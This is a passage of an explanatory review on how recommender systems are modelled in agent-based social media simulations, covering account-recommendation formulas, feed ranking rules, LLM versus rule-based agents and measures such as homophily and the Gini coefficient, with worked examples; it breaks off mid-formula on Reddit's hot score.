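# Recommender systems in social media simulations: effects on ties and exposure

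## What a simulated social media platform contains

A simulated social media platform is a computer program in which artificial users write posts, read each other's posts and decide whom to follow, while an algorithm chooses what each of them sees. Researchers build these programs to study, for example, whether recommendation algorithms on real platforms push users into separate camps or direct most of the audience to a few accounts. The programs are agent-based models, in which the modeller specifies how individuals behave, lets many of them interact, and looks at the resulting pattern in the whole population. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s.

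Nearly all of these platforms contain agents, posts, a follow graph and a recommender. The agents are the simulated users. In the simplest models, an agent is little more than a number. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) gives each agent an opinion between −1 and 1, while *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) gives each one an age, an education, a political leaning, interests and a personality. Posts range from a record of author, time and opinion to a written text with hashtags. The follow graph is the network of all ties between accounts. Ties run one way in some models, as on X, and both ways in others, as between Facebook friends. The recommender takes a pool of candidate posts or accounts and picks the ones that an agent will see.

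The fifth part, the clock, is easy to overlook. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets one step to three minutes and activates each agent according to its own hourly activity pattern. Zhao and colleagues update every agent at once, while other models activate a single agent per step. A result reported "after 200 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much an average user does in a step.

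### Once through the loop

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a deliberately minimal platform with 500 agents. At each step, the program activates one agent at random. The recommender fills that agent's feed with ten posts: five from accounts it follows and five widely reposted ones from accounts it does not follow. The agent can then repost something or write its own post about a news headline. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of how the wording of agents' personas affects polarization, uses a very similar platform and describes how ties form there. After reposting something, an agent sees the author's biography and follower count, then decides whether to follow the author.

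The repost adds to the post's count, so the recommender is more likely to show it to agents who don't follow the author. If the agent followed the author, the author's later posts can appear in the half of its feed reserved for accounts it follows. The next agent to act therefore encounters a slightly different platform. Over 10,000 steps, each agent gets about twenty turns, and these small changes accumulate.

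Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, describe the same loop as a sequence of states. The state of the platform at time *t* has four components: the network, the posts in circulation, the record of who interacted with what, and the recommender itself. In each step, users act, and then the posts, the network and the recommender are updated in that order. The recommender is a neural network that learns from past interactions and is retrained every five steps. Without retraining, its accuracy at telling real interactions from random pairings fell from 0.85 to 0.71 by step 50, where 0.5 is guessing. The platform had drifted away from the recommender's training data. Some of that drift would presumably occur without recommendations, since users post and follow anyway.

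In some simulators, what agents see does not change whom they follow. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) keeps the follow graph fixed for all 720 hourly rounds of its main experiment and has agents react to a random post from their feed. Since neither taste nor tie formation plays a role, differences in who gets seen must come from the ranking rule and the network. However, this design cannot show how a recommender affects ties.

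### Recommending accounts and recommending posts

Platforms recommend both accounts and posts. Account recommendation suggests people to follow or befriend, as "people you may know" does on Facebook. If the user accepts, the graph gains a new tie, and the user keeps receiving posts through it until someone removes it. Feed recommendation chooses and orders the posts a user sees now, without changing the graph.

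*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compares adding ties with widening exposure in a network of 100 agents with about five ties each. One condition adds 200 recommended ties before the run begins. The other adds no ties but shows every post to four extra agents outside the author's circle. The two changes match by design, since 200 new ties give each agent four more neighbours on average. They are also large, as the first nearly doubles the number of ties in the network. Agents cannot refuse a suggestion, an assumption the paper lists among its limitations.

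The same work separates how a recommendation takes effect from how the algorithm picks its candidates. For instance, the number of shared neighbours can be used to suggest friends, but Zhao and colleagues use it to choose posts for a feed.

In many models, feed recommendations also affect ties indirectly. Agents in Y Social can form ties by picking from a list of suggested accounts or by reading a post and deciding to follow its author. In Zhao and colleagues' model, an agent sometimes drops an account it disagrees with and replaces it with one whose recommended post it agrees with, so the feed algorithm determines which accounts are available as replacements. Whether a simulated feed can alter ties depends on the modeller's choice, which is worth checking before comparing two results.

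### Why researchers simulate

The loop also makes it hard to isolate the recommender's effect using data from real platforms. Suppose that the users of some platform mostly follow people who share their politics. They may prefer such people, or the recommender may have shown them few others. Probably both happened, with each follow leading the recommender to show more of the same, and the resulting follow graph does not reveal how much each contributed. Koley and Digrajkar note that users who take up recommendations differ systematically from those who do not, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the algorithm's effect either. Morini and colleagues similarly argue against attributing an unequal distribution of attention on a deployed platform to the recommender alone.

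Researchers have trouble getting even these data. Rossetti and colleagues complained in 2024 that platforms were cutting back access, including for research. An archive of everything users saw would still lack the posts that the recommender could have shown them but didn't, which researchers need to determine what the ranking did. A simulator routinely stores those posts.

A randomised experiment on live users would remove much of the confusion. Morini and colleagues call controlled studies the gold standard but say they remain rare because data is restricted and the studies are hard to run. Platforms seldom publish their own tests, and experiments that might polarize their subjects face ethical limits.

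A modeller can run a simulation twice from the same starting network with the same random numbers, changing only the recommender, and compare the results. The difference is the recommender's causal effect on the simulated users. How far the result applies to real people depends on how well the simulated users represent them.

### Rules or language models

Modellers have two ways of making an agent act. A rule-based agent follows fixed formulas. In Zhao and colleagues' model, agents ignore posts more than 0.45 from their own opinion and move part of the way towards the average of the rest. Three numbers set how far the agents move, how readily they swap the accounts they follow, and how often they repost. Zhao and colleagues could therefore run the model across the whole range of these settings and see where its behaviour changes.

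A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses an LLM agent's actions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which gives the model the role of a Twitter user with a certain name, age, gender and education, lists some posts, and instructs it to behave naturally. The model can then like, comment, repost or follow. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), which simulates the Chinese platform Weibo, the model also receives each post's popularity figures and the agent's recent history.

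LLM agents are useful in a simulation because they can respond to wording. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed LLM agents a post in favour of remote work, in a neutral version and in one with a dismissive sentence added. On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, agents who disagreed moved towards the author by an average of 0.23 after the neutral version and 0.06 after the rude one. A model that reduces a post to its stance would treat the two versions as identical. Responding to tone is only an advantage if people respond in roughly the same way, and the reliability of LLM agents is in dispute.

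Modellers have less control over agents driven by a language model than over agents that follow written rules, which may be crude but can be read. Koley and Digrajkar chose rules partly because changing one instruction in a prompt can unintentionally disturb other behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg add, in their review of the field, that language models are black boxes that can answer the same prompt differently each time.

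Cost also limits simulations that use LLM agents. Koley and Digrajkar estimated in 2025 that their 18 experimental settings, with only 100 agents, would have cost about $50,000 with the richest kind of LLM agent, assuming a commercial model that charges for every call. Yang and colleagues ran up to a million agents on openly available models, so the number of agents alone is no longer the obstacle. Repeating runs across many settings is harder. Larooij and Törnberg's runs with 500 agents took several hours each, which they say limited how many settings they could explore.

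Some simulations mix the two types. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 participants in an online movement. A language model acts for the 300 most influential and active ones, and a formula updates the attitudes of the other 700. The 300 influence the 700, but not the reverse. *GASim* (2026) reassigns agents between the two types during the run, according to how varied the opinions around each agent are.

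Zhang and colleagues also report a comparison in which LLM decisions replaced the rules in ten classic agent-based models, while the agents kept the same information and possible actions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the average result of the rules, new runs of the rules scored 0.91 and the three language models scored between 0.89 and 0.90. An LLM agent given only the information the rule uses therefore behaves much like the rule, but at far greater expense. The test did not compare either kind of model with real people.

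### Measuring the outcome

Studies use a small set of terms to describe networks and audiences. In the examples below, a connected triple is an account and two of its neighbours.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | The tendency of similar people to have ties with each other | In a population split evenly between two parties, 80% of ties join members of the same party |
| Transitivity | The share of connected triples that form closed triangles | Ana, Ben and Chloe are all friends, and Chloe also knows Dev: three of five triples are closed, which gives 0.6 |
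| Triadic closure | The forming of a tie between two accounts that share a neighbour | Ana befriends Dev, whom she met through Chloe; transitivity rises to 0.75 |
| E-I index | Cross-group ties minus within-group ties, divided by all ties | −0.84 means that 92% of ties are within groups and 8% cross between them |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality, from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one holds everything) | Four accounts with 25 followers each give 0; if one of them has all 100, the result is 0.75 |
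| Coverage | The share of posts or creators that appear in at least one feed | 1.8% means that about 98 of every 100 posts reach nobody |

Homophily is a pattern of ties between similar people, whatever the cause. It can result from people's preferences or from a recommender that suggests only similar people. Measuring it requires a baseline, because chance alone creates some ties between similar people. In Zhao and colleagues' model, about 40% of ties in a random network join agents with similar opinions, so they rescale their index to set that level at 0 and complete homophily at 1.

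The E-I index has no such correction. Random mixing gives a score of 0 when two groups are the same size, but about −0.64 when one of them makes up 90% of the population, because most available partners belong to the majority. The −0.84 in the table is the average over five runs of Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, where the groups are Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans. Comparing it with a figure from another population requires knowing the group sizes in both.

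"Clustering" is also ambiguous, because some authors use it to mean transitivity and others use it to mean an average over accounts. For the average, they compute the share of pairs of each account's neighbours that are connected, then give every account equal weight, whether it has two neighbours or two hundred. Koley and Digrajkar report transitivity of about 0.25 and average clustering of about 0.7 from the same simulator.

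For *n* accounts with follower counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, sorted from smallest to largest, the Gini coefficient is the sum of (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ over all accounts, divided by *n* times the total number of followers. On Larooij and Törnberg's platform it is 0.83, and the top tenth of users hold 75 to 80% of all followers. The same formula works for reposts or appearances in feeds, but the results can differ widely. For reposts on the same platform, the coefficient is 0.94. Coverage is the share of posts that at least one person saw, regardless of how many people saw each one. It is 1.8% in Morini and colleagues' simulation of a feed that ranks all posts by popularity. Their Gini coefficient counts the unseen posts as zeros; leaving them out would make the same feed look more equal.

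All of these measures concern ties and exposure. They do not measure polarization in the sense of opinions moving apart, although people often use the same name for both in public debate. If two equal camps hold mild views, at −0.2 and +0.2, and their members follow only their own side, segregation is complete, but the variance of opinion, a common measure of polarization, is only 0.04. If half the population is instead at −1 and half at +1, and they follow each other at random, the variance is 1, its maximum, and there is no segregation.

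Simulations can also separate changes in opinion from changes in ties. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues showed posts to extra readers who were close to the author in network and opinion, the variance of opinion ended 0.12 higher than the 0.64 reached without recommendations, although no ties formed or broke. The increase was about a third smaller when they compared runs with equal numbers of posts read. Zhao and colleagues let ties and opinions change together and measure each separately. In their model, either can change first, and which one does depends partly on the recommender.

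## How account recommendation is modelled

To simulate a "people you may know" feature, the program uses a formula to score pairs of accounts that have no tie yet, then suggests the highest-scoring ones to agents. When an agent accepts a suggestion, the program adds a tie to the follow graph, and in many models it also deletes an old tie.

The candidate pool consists of all pairs of agents without a tie. A network of 100 agents, the size Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use, has 4,950 possible pairs. About 250 already have a tie, leaving about 4,700 to score. Other models limit the pool to friends of friends.

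Even in simulations where a language model runs the agents, a formula, rather than the model, often chooses among the suggested accounts. In Y Social, by Rossetti and colleagues, the program draws up a shortlist, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one account at random, so accounts with higher scores are more likely to be picked. The modeller can also make the shortlist favour accounts that share the agent's political leaning.

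Most of the formulas come from research on link prediction, which means guessing which ties a network will gain next. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, compared many of them on networks of physicists who had written papers together, using collaborations from 1994 to 1996 to predict new ones from 1997 to 1999. Several formulas did 40 to 50 times better than random guessing, but random guesses were right less than 0.5% of the time, so most predictions were still wrong.

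Simulations use these predictors to create ties. A good predictor will suggest some ties that would have formed anyway, so the measured effect of a recommender depends on whether agents in the model can also find each other without it.

### Scoring a pair of accounts

A network of seven accounts is enough to compare the formulas. Its nine ties are A-B, A-C, B-C, B-D, C-D, D-E, E-F, E-G and F-G. A, B, C and D form one group, E, F and G form the other, and D-E is the only tie between them. D already has ties with B, C and E, so the candidates to recommend to D are A, F and G.

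**Common neighbours** scores a pair of accounts, *u* and *v*, by the number of neighbours they share. If Γ(*u*) is the set of *u*'s neighbours, the score is |Γ(*u*) ∩ Γ(*v*)|. The reasoning is that people with many friends in common move in the same circles and are likely to meet. D scores 2 with A because they share B and C, but only 1 with F or G because it shares only E with each.

Counting shared neighbours favours accounts with many ties, since they share a few neighbours with almost everyone. **Jaccard similarity** corrects for this by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of accounts that neighbour either one: |Γ(*u*) ∩ Γ(*v*)| / |Γ(*u*) ∪ Γ(*v*)|. Suppose a user has ten friends. One candidate has 100 friends and shares five of them with the user, while another has four friends and shares three. The first candidate ranks higher by common neighbours, but the second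 ranks higher by Jaccard similarity, at 0.27 to 0.05. In the small network, D and A share two of three neighbours, so their similarity is 2/3, while D and F share one of four, so theirs is 1/4.

**Adamic-Adar** sums 1/log |Γ(*z*)| over every shared neighbour *z*, so well-connected neighbours count for less, as *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015) explains. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised it to compare personal home pages, on the principle that sharing a rare feature is more informative than sharing a common one. With natural logarithms, a shared friend with three ties adds 0.91 to the score, and one with 1,000 ties adds 0.14. B, C and E have three ties each, so here the formula ranks D's candidates in the same order as a plain count.

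All three scores are zero for accounts that share no neighbour, so the formulas can rank only friends of friends, even if the candidate pool contains every account.

**Personalised PageRank**, which Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg call rooted PageRank, can reach accounts further away in the network. A walker starts at the user's account. At each step, it jumps back to the start with probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. For a walk from *u*, the score *p*(*v*) is (1 − α) times the sum of *p*(*w*)/|Γ(*w*)| over all neighbours *w* of *v*, plus α if *v* is *u*. Accounts score well if many short paths lead to them. A higher α keeps the walker closer to the user's account and makes the suggestions more personal. With α at 0.15, the value Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use, a walker from D spends 9.7%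 of its time at A and 6.9% at F.

The same authors also make the walker's path depend on opinions. They give each tie the weight 1 − |*o*ᵤ − *o*ᵥ|/2, where *o*ᵤ and *o*ᵥ are the two accounts' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight falls from 1 for accounts with the same opinion to 0 for accounts at opposite extremes. The walker chooses among an account's ties in proportion to their weights. Suppose A, B, C and D hold the opinion +0.5 and the others −0.5. The tie D-E then has weight 0.5, and a walker moving on from D goes to E one time in five instead of one in three.

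| Formula | D's score for A | D's score for F or G |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Adamic-Adar | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Personalised PageRank | 0.097 | 0.069 |
| PageRank weighted by opinion | 0.113 | 0.056 |

The weighted version compares opinions along the ties between A and D rather than comparing A's opinion with D's directly, so D scores poorly if it agrees with A but the account connecting them doesn't. PageRank scores also depend on the starting point. A random walk from A spends 14.5% of its time at D, while one from D spends 9.7% of its time at A. Where ties run both ways, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use the higher of the two scores.

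One-way ties require other adjustments. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) use a directed Jaccard index, which compares the accounts that a user *u* follows with the accounts that follow a candidate *v*. Their printed formula has *u* in both places, evidently by mistake, since the overlap would then be the same for every candidate. They also test SALSA, a method that Twitter used for its suggestions. SALSA collects the accounts with the highest PageRank scores around the user, looks up whom those accounts follow, and passes scores back and forth between the two sets until the scores stabilize.

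*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) adds collaborative filtering, which compresses who follows whom into a short list of numbers for each account and uses those numbers to suggest accounts.

### What a single suggestion does

Every formula in the table ranks A first for D. If D accepts, the new tie A-D closes two triangles. Transitivity rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the E-I index moves from −0.78 to −0.80, slightly closer to complete segregation. If D forms a tie with F instead, transitivity stays at 0.60 and the index moves to −0.60.

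Four of the five formulas do not use information about groups or opinions. They rank A first because two of D's three neighbours belong to D's own group, and both are connected to A. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) call the result of such rules "inadvertent echo chambers". In their model, agents form ties with accounts that share many of their neighbours, and opinions can polarize even though no agent tries to avoid disagreement.

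However, this result depends on the small network already being segregated. Suppose the nine ties stay the same but A belongs to the same group as E, F and G. Jaccard similarity still suggests A to D, and transitivity still rises to 0.75. But the A-D tie now crosses between the groups, so the E-I index rises from −0.33 to −0.20, which indicates more mixing. A formula based only on ties reproduces their existing pattern, so it increases segregation only where that pattern follows group lines.

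The result also depends on the formula. Preferential attachment, another option in Y Social, scores a pair by multiplying the two accounts' numbers of neighbours, so it favours pairs of popular accounts. In the original network, the highest-scoring pairs are B-E and C-E, which both link the two groups. Adding either one moves the index to −0.60 and lowers transitivity to 0.57. The example therefore shows that a rule ignoring group membership can favour ties within groups, but not that it will do so on every graph.

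### From scores to ties

Two simulations with the same formula can still produce different networks, because the modeller also decides how to use the scores.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues rank all pairs in a single list and add the top 200. Y Social ranks candidates separately for each agent, as Cinus and colleagues do. A single list may give many suggestions to a tightly knit cluster and none to an agent on the fringe, whereas separate lists give every agent suggestions.

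The number of suggestions can matter even more. If the program adds only the best pair in the seven-account network by Jaccard similarity, it adds A-D, and segregation rises slightly. If it gives every account its best suggestion, A and D get each other, B and C each get E, F and G each get D, and E gets B or C. If the accounts accept them all, the network gains five ties, four of them between the groups, and the E-I index moves to −0.29. A single list of the five best pairs would contain the same ties. A-D was the only missing tie within either group, so every other suggestion had to link the two groups.

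A small simulated network can nearly run out of ties to add within groups, whereas a real network has far more left to add. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues varied how many ties they added, adding a very large number sometimes left opinions less polarized than adding a moderate number. They suggest that the extra ties may have brought more agents into contact with others who disagreed with them.

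Some models also leave room for chance. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, draw each new tie at random, with a probability proportional to

[*c*(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

where *c* is the number of common neighbours. The small constant ε gives accounts with no common neighbours some chance. The exponent η sets how strictly the recommender follows the count. With η at 0 the choice is random. If ε is negligible, D gets A half the time when η is 1 and 80% of the time when η is 3. A similar expression, which falls as the distance between two opinions grows, provides a second set of probabilities, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1 blends the two. At ρ = 0 only the common neighbours count, as in the model of Santos, Lelkes and Levin. A single model can thus represent a cautious or an aggressive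 recommender, based on friends, opinions or both.

Modellers must also choose between recommending once and recommending throughout the run. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues add all their ties at the start, so their opinion-weighted version uses only the agents' starting opinions, and the ties remain even if agents later change their minds. With repeated recommendation, each new tie changes the scores used for the next suggestion. If D happens to form a tie with F, for example, D and G then share two neighbours, and their Jaccard similarity rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the same as that of D and A. Ties between groups can therefore lead to more such ties, just as ties within groups do.

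Cinus and colleagues make one suggestion at a time while opinions are changing. They stop making suggestions once accepted ones reach 40% of the number of ties, or about 2,200 in a network of 400 accounts, and then let opinions continue to develop.

In the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, every agent makes a new tie at every step throughout the simulation. Over ten steps, an agent makes ten new ties, but under the paper's standard settings its opinion can move by at most two points on a scale from −10 to 10. The simulated users therefore replace their ties much faster than they change their opinions, which may not be true of people.

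### Adding ties or replacing them

Every added tie makes the network denser, so agents hear from more accounts. It then becomes hard to tell whether an effect came from which accounts they were connected to or from how many. Dantas Franco et al. and Cinus et al. avoid this problem by deleting one of an agent's old ties at random whenever it gains a new one. Both justify the swap by limited attention, since people may add more and more contacts but keep up with only a few.

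When a new tie replaces an old one, the same recommendation can have different effects depending on which tie is dropped. Suppose that D accepts A and drops B, C or E at random. If D drops B or C, the E-I index stays at −0.78. If D drops E, the network splits into two halves with no tie between them, and the index falls to −1. Cinus and colleagues encountered such splits at full scale. They chose their limit of 40% by raising the number of recommendations until the network split, then using the last value before that happened.

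They also checked how much the results depend on which tie is deleted. They measured the correlation between each agent's opinion and the average opinion of its neighbours. In one set of networks with little initial homophily or community structure, personalised PageRank with random deletion changed this correlation by −0.03, compared with runs that had no recommender. When agents tended to drop the accounts they disagreed with most, the change was +0.64. Hardly any of that increase can come from the recommender, which was the same in both versions. The runs without a recommender deleted no ties, so the difference from them includes the effects of unfollowing as well as those of the recommender. A control in which agents swap ties at random would separate the two.

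### Friend-of-a-friend rewiring

Some models recommend accounts without using scores. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) represents the recommendation algorithm as a rule for rewiring ties. Each of the model's 100 agents holds one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent either copies the opinion of a random neighbour or moves one of its ties to a neighbour of a neighbour who shares its opinion. If the agent tries to rewire and no such account exists, nothing changes. In the comparison condition, the agent may connect to anyone in the network with the same opinion, which the authors interpret as free choice without an algorithm.

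This shortcut keeps the central feature of suggestions based on mutual friends, that they come from nearby in the network, and has no ranking formula to tune. Both conditions require matching opinions, so any difference between them must come from the limit on distance. Veider and colleagues could also run each setting 500 times and try it on three types of network.

People also meet friends of friends without an algorithm. *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth, 2023) uses nearly the same rule, with new contacts at most two steps away and of similar opinion, to represent how social networks ordinarily change rather than what a platform recommends. Veider and colleagues compare their rule with free choice, in which an agent can find any like-minded stranger as easily as a friend's friend, but this does not resemble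 life without a recommender either. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of a short search distance, which is only partly due to an algorithm. They also note that they have not calibrated the model to data.

Frei and colleagues tested the limit on distance and the preference for similar opinions in different combinations to separate their effects. In their model, an outside influence slowly pushes a divided population towards cooperation, and they measured how fast agreement spread. It spread more slowly when agents formed ties only with like-minded accounts, and faster when they sought out opponents. Whether new contacts came from within two steps or from outside the agent's own cluster made little difference. Veider and colleagues found that the limit on distance broke their networks into many small pieces. The two results are compatible, since the first is about the speed of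 opinion change and the second is about the shape of the network. However, a friend-of-a-friend rule that also requires agreement builds in a strong preference for similar people before the algorithm has any effect.

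## How feed ranking is modelled

Posts age quickly, so the candidates for a feed change from hour to hour, and the recommender runs again whenever an agent opens its feed. The modeller chooses which posts can appear (the candidate pool), the formula that orders them (the ranking rule), and how places in the feed are split between posts from accounts the agent follows (in-network) and posts from all other accounts (out-of-network).

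The other two decisions can matter as much as the formula, though descriptions of simulations tend to focus on the formula. When Morini and colleagues ranked posts by popularity, well-connected accounts gained an advantage if the recommender favoured followed accounts, but not if it searched the whole platform.

### Six feeds in one simulator

That experiment used six recommenders in Y Social. All six fill a feed with 12 places and can show a post for 36 simulated hours after it is published. Comments can fill these places under the same rules as posts.

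| Recommender | Where candidates come from | What puts them in order |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-chronological | Whole platform | Newest first |
| Popularity | Whole platform | Two points per reaction, one per comment |
| Collaborative filtering | Whole platform | Number of similar users who liked the post |
| Follower, reverse-chronological | Up to 60% of places for followed accounts, the rest from the whole platform | Newest first in both parts |
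| Follower, popularity | The same 60% quota | Points in both parts |
| Linear ranker | Three pools merged into one | Weighted sum of six signals |

An example with eight posts and a feed of five places is enough to compare four of these recommenders. In this example, the quota reserves three of the five places for posts from followed accounts. The ticks mark the posts each recommender would show.

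| Post | Author | Age in hours | Points | Newest first | Popularity | Follower, newest first | Follower, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not followed | 1 | 0 | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| 2 | Not followed | 2 | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | Not followed | 3 | 1 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 4 | Not followed | 4 | 0 | ✓ | | | |
| 5 | Followed | 5 | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | Followed | 12 | 0 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7 | Not followed | 20 | 22 | | ✓ | | ✓ |
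| 8 | Followed | 30 | 10 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Post 6 is half a day old and has no reactions. It appears in neither platform-wide feed, but it appears in both follower feeds, including the one ranked by popularity, because there it competes only with other posts by accounts the agent follows. In a platform-wide chronological feed, everyone who looks at the same moment sees much the same newest posts, so 1,000 agents compete for the same 12 places. In Morini and colleagues' network, an agent has about 20 neighbours, and the posts competing for the reserved places differ from reader to reader, so far more posts reach at least one reader.

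Popularity ranking is circular in a way the table doesn't show. A post earns points only from agents who have seen it, and they see it only if it already ranks well. When posts have equal points, the newer one ranks higher, so a new post with no points can still appear in the feed, but only while fewer than 12 eligible posts have any points.

Collaborative filtering ranks posts by who liked them, not by what they are about. For an agent *u*, the program counts how many liked posts *u* has in common with each of the other agents and keeps the 50 agents with the largest overlap. A post's score is the number of those 50 who liked it. The program leaves out *u*'s own posts and anything *u* has already liked, breaks ties in favour of newer posts, and picks posts at random for an agent that hasn't liked anything yet.

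The overlap is a plain count of shared likes, so an agent that gives many likes will look similar to almost everyone, as with common neighbours in account recommendation. Once the 50 agents are chosen, the size of the overlap no longer matters, so an agent with one shared like has the same weight as an agent with twenty.

The rule's effect depends heavily on how agents decide what to like. Here they react at random so, as Morini and colleagues point out, two agents with many likes in common have seen similar feeds but need not share any taste. On real platforms, collaborative filtering often favours items that are already popular, because it learns from records in which a few items have most of the likes. The simulated platform has no items that stay popular for the algorithm to favour.

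### Weighted mixtures

Y Social's sixth recommender, the linear ranker, works in two stages. It first collects up to 100 candidates from each of three pools: recent posts with the quota for followed accounts, popular posts, and posts chosen by collaborative filtering. After removing duplicates, it gives each post the score

0.28*R* + 0.25*F* + 0.15*A* + 0.08*A*′ + 0.16*T* + 0.08*σ*

- *R* is recency, e^(−age/10), with age in hours.
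- *F* is 1 if the agent follows the author and 0 otherwise.
- *A* is affinity, log(1 + the number of the author's posts that the agent has liked).
- *A*′ stands for recent affinity, but the program simply sets it to half of *A*.
- *T* is the Jaccard similarity between the post's topic and the topics the agent has dealt with so far.
- *σ* is log(1 + *c*), where *c* counts the author's followers who have at least one liked post in common with the agent, up to 100.

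If everything else is equal, a post by a followed account ranks above a brand-new post by a stranger until the followed account's post is about 22 hours old. By then, its recency has fallen to 0.11 and the bonus of 0.25 no longer makes up the difference.

The weights are a poor guide to how much each signal affects the ranking. With natural logarithms, *σ* adds 0.24 to the score when 20 of the author's followers qualify, about as much as following the author does. With 100 it adds 0.37, more than any post can get for being new. Since *c* can't exceed the number of followers, this signal gives authors with many followers a sizeable bonus, even though its weight is the joint lowest. Topic has twice that weight but much less effect. Each post has one topic out of ten, and an agent's list of topics only ever grows. Once the list contains all ten, every post has a topic similarity of 0.1, which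 adds the same 0.016 to each score, so topic no longer affects the order.

Morini and colleagues warn that the terms in the linear ranker are on different scales and that the weights were not fitted to real behaviour. They present the ranker as one illustration of a multi-signal feed, which seems right, because equally plausible weights could favour different authors.

In *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, Gausen, Guo and Luk tried to infer the weights of ranking signals from data. Their model of X has 1,500 agents, and each agent's candidate pool contains only posts by its neighbours. The model ranks these posts probabilistically using four weighted signals: recency, closeness of belief, popularity and chance. The weights add up to 1. An online agent reads about 40 posts on average.

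The weights come from a genetic algorithm, which tries out a set of candidate solutions, keeps the best and recombines them. Candidates were judged by how closely the timing of simulated retweets matched that of real ones, for 50 tweets on each of three topics from February 2023. With 50 candidates, ten generations and five runs per tweet, the search takes about 125,000 short simulations per topic, which would be hard to run with LLM agents.

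In the best fit for tweets about the earthquake in Turkey, belief had 50% of the weight and popularity had 43%. For the Brit Awards, chance had about half, popularity had 35% and belief had just over 10%. For a balloon incident in the news that month, belief had about half. Recency had very little weight in all three.

These figures can't be taken as the settings of X's algorithm, because feeds are private and the search could use only retweets. In the model, an agent's chance of retweeting a post it has read does not depend on whether it agrees with the post. If real users prefer to share what they agree with, that preference will be included in the algorithm's fitted weight for "belief". The large share for chance in the Brit Awards data also suggests that the other signals explained those retweets rather poorly.

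### Matching posts to interests

Of the rankers described so far, only the linear one uses a post's topic, which is represented by a single label. Simulators whose agents write real text can compare that text with the reader's interests using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from texts. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

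In OASIS, Yang and colleagues use this method for out-of-network posts on their version of X and rank in-network posts by number of likes. The embeddings come from TwHIN-BERT, a language model trained on more than seven billion tweets. It matches "Barry Allen" with "The Flash", two names for the same comic-book hero, which the general-purpose model BERT failed to do. The program embeds each user's profile together with their recent posts. In the experiments based on real accounts, another language model first expanded each short profile into a fuller description of the person.

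The score of a post for a given user is *R* × *F* × *S*:

- *R* = ln((271.8 − age)/100) measures recency.
- *F* = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1)) measures the author's audience.
- *S* is the cosine similarity between the post's embedding and the user's.

For a new post, *R* is ln 2.718, or 1. *F* is 1 for every author with fewer than 1,000 followers and reaches 2 at a million. If an account with a million followers publishes a post with a similarity of 0.4 to the reader's interests, and an account with 500 followers publishes one with a similarity of 0.6, the scores are 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The larger account's post ranks higher even though it matches the reader's interests less well. It would continue to outrank a similar new post from the smaller account until it reached age 60.

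In a network of fewer than 1,000 agents, no agent can have enough simulated followers to raise *F* above 1, so the bonus for famous accounts has no effect unless the modeller imports follower counts from real profiles.

*R* falls slowly at first and reaches zero at age 171.8. The paper does not give the unit, but if age counts time steps of three minutes, this is a little under nine hours. After that *R* is negative, so a better match lowers the score. At age 200, a post with similarity 0.6 scores −0.20 and one with similarity 0.2 scores −0.07, so the less relevant post ranks higher. From age 271.8 the logarithm is undefined. Yang and colleagues' experiments on how news spreads covered only 50 time steps, so if age is measured in time steps, posts written during the run would not have reached these ages. Researchers using the formula for a longer simulation would need to check how the program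 handles old posts.

Koley and Digrajkar also tested a ranker based on similarity alone. Each agent has a list of 30 numbers for its interest in 30 topics, and each post has a similar list, derived from its author's, instead of text. The ranker scores a post for a reader by the cosine between their lists, so it tends to show readers posts by authors with similar interests.

### Votes and age on a simulated Reddit

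For Reddit, Yang and colleagues adopted a formula that the platform had made public, the "hot score". With *u* upvotes, *d* downvotes and submission time *t* in seconds, it is

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀)/45,000

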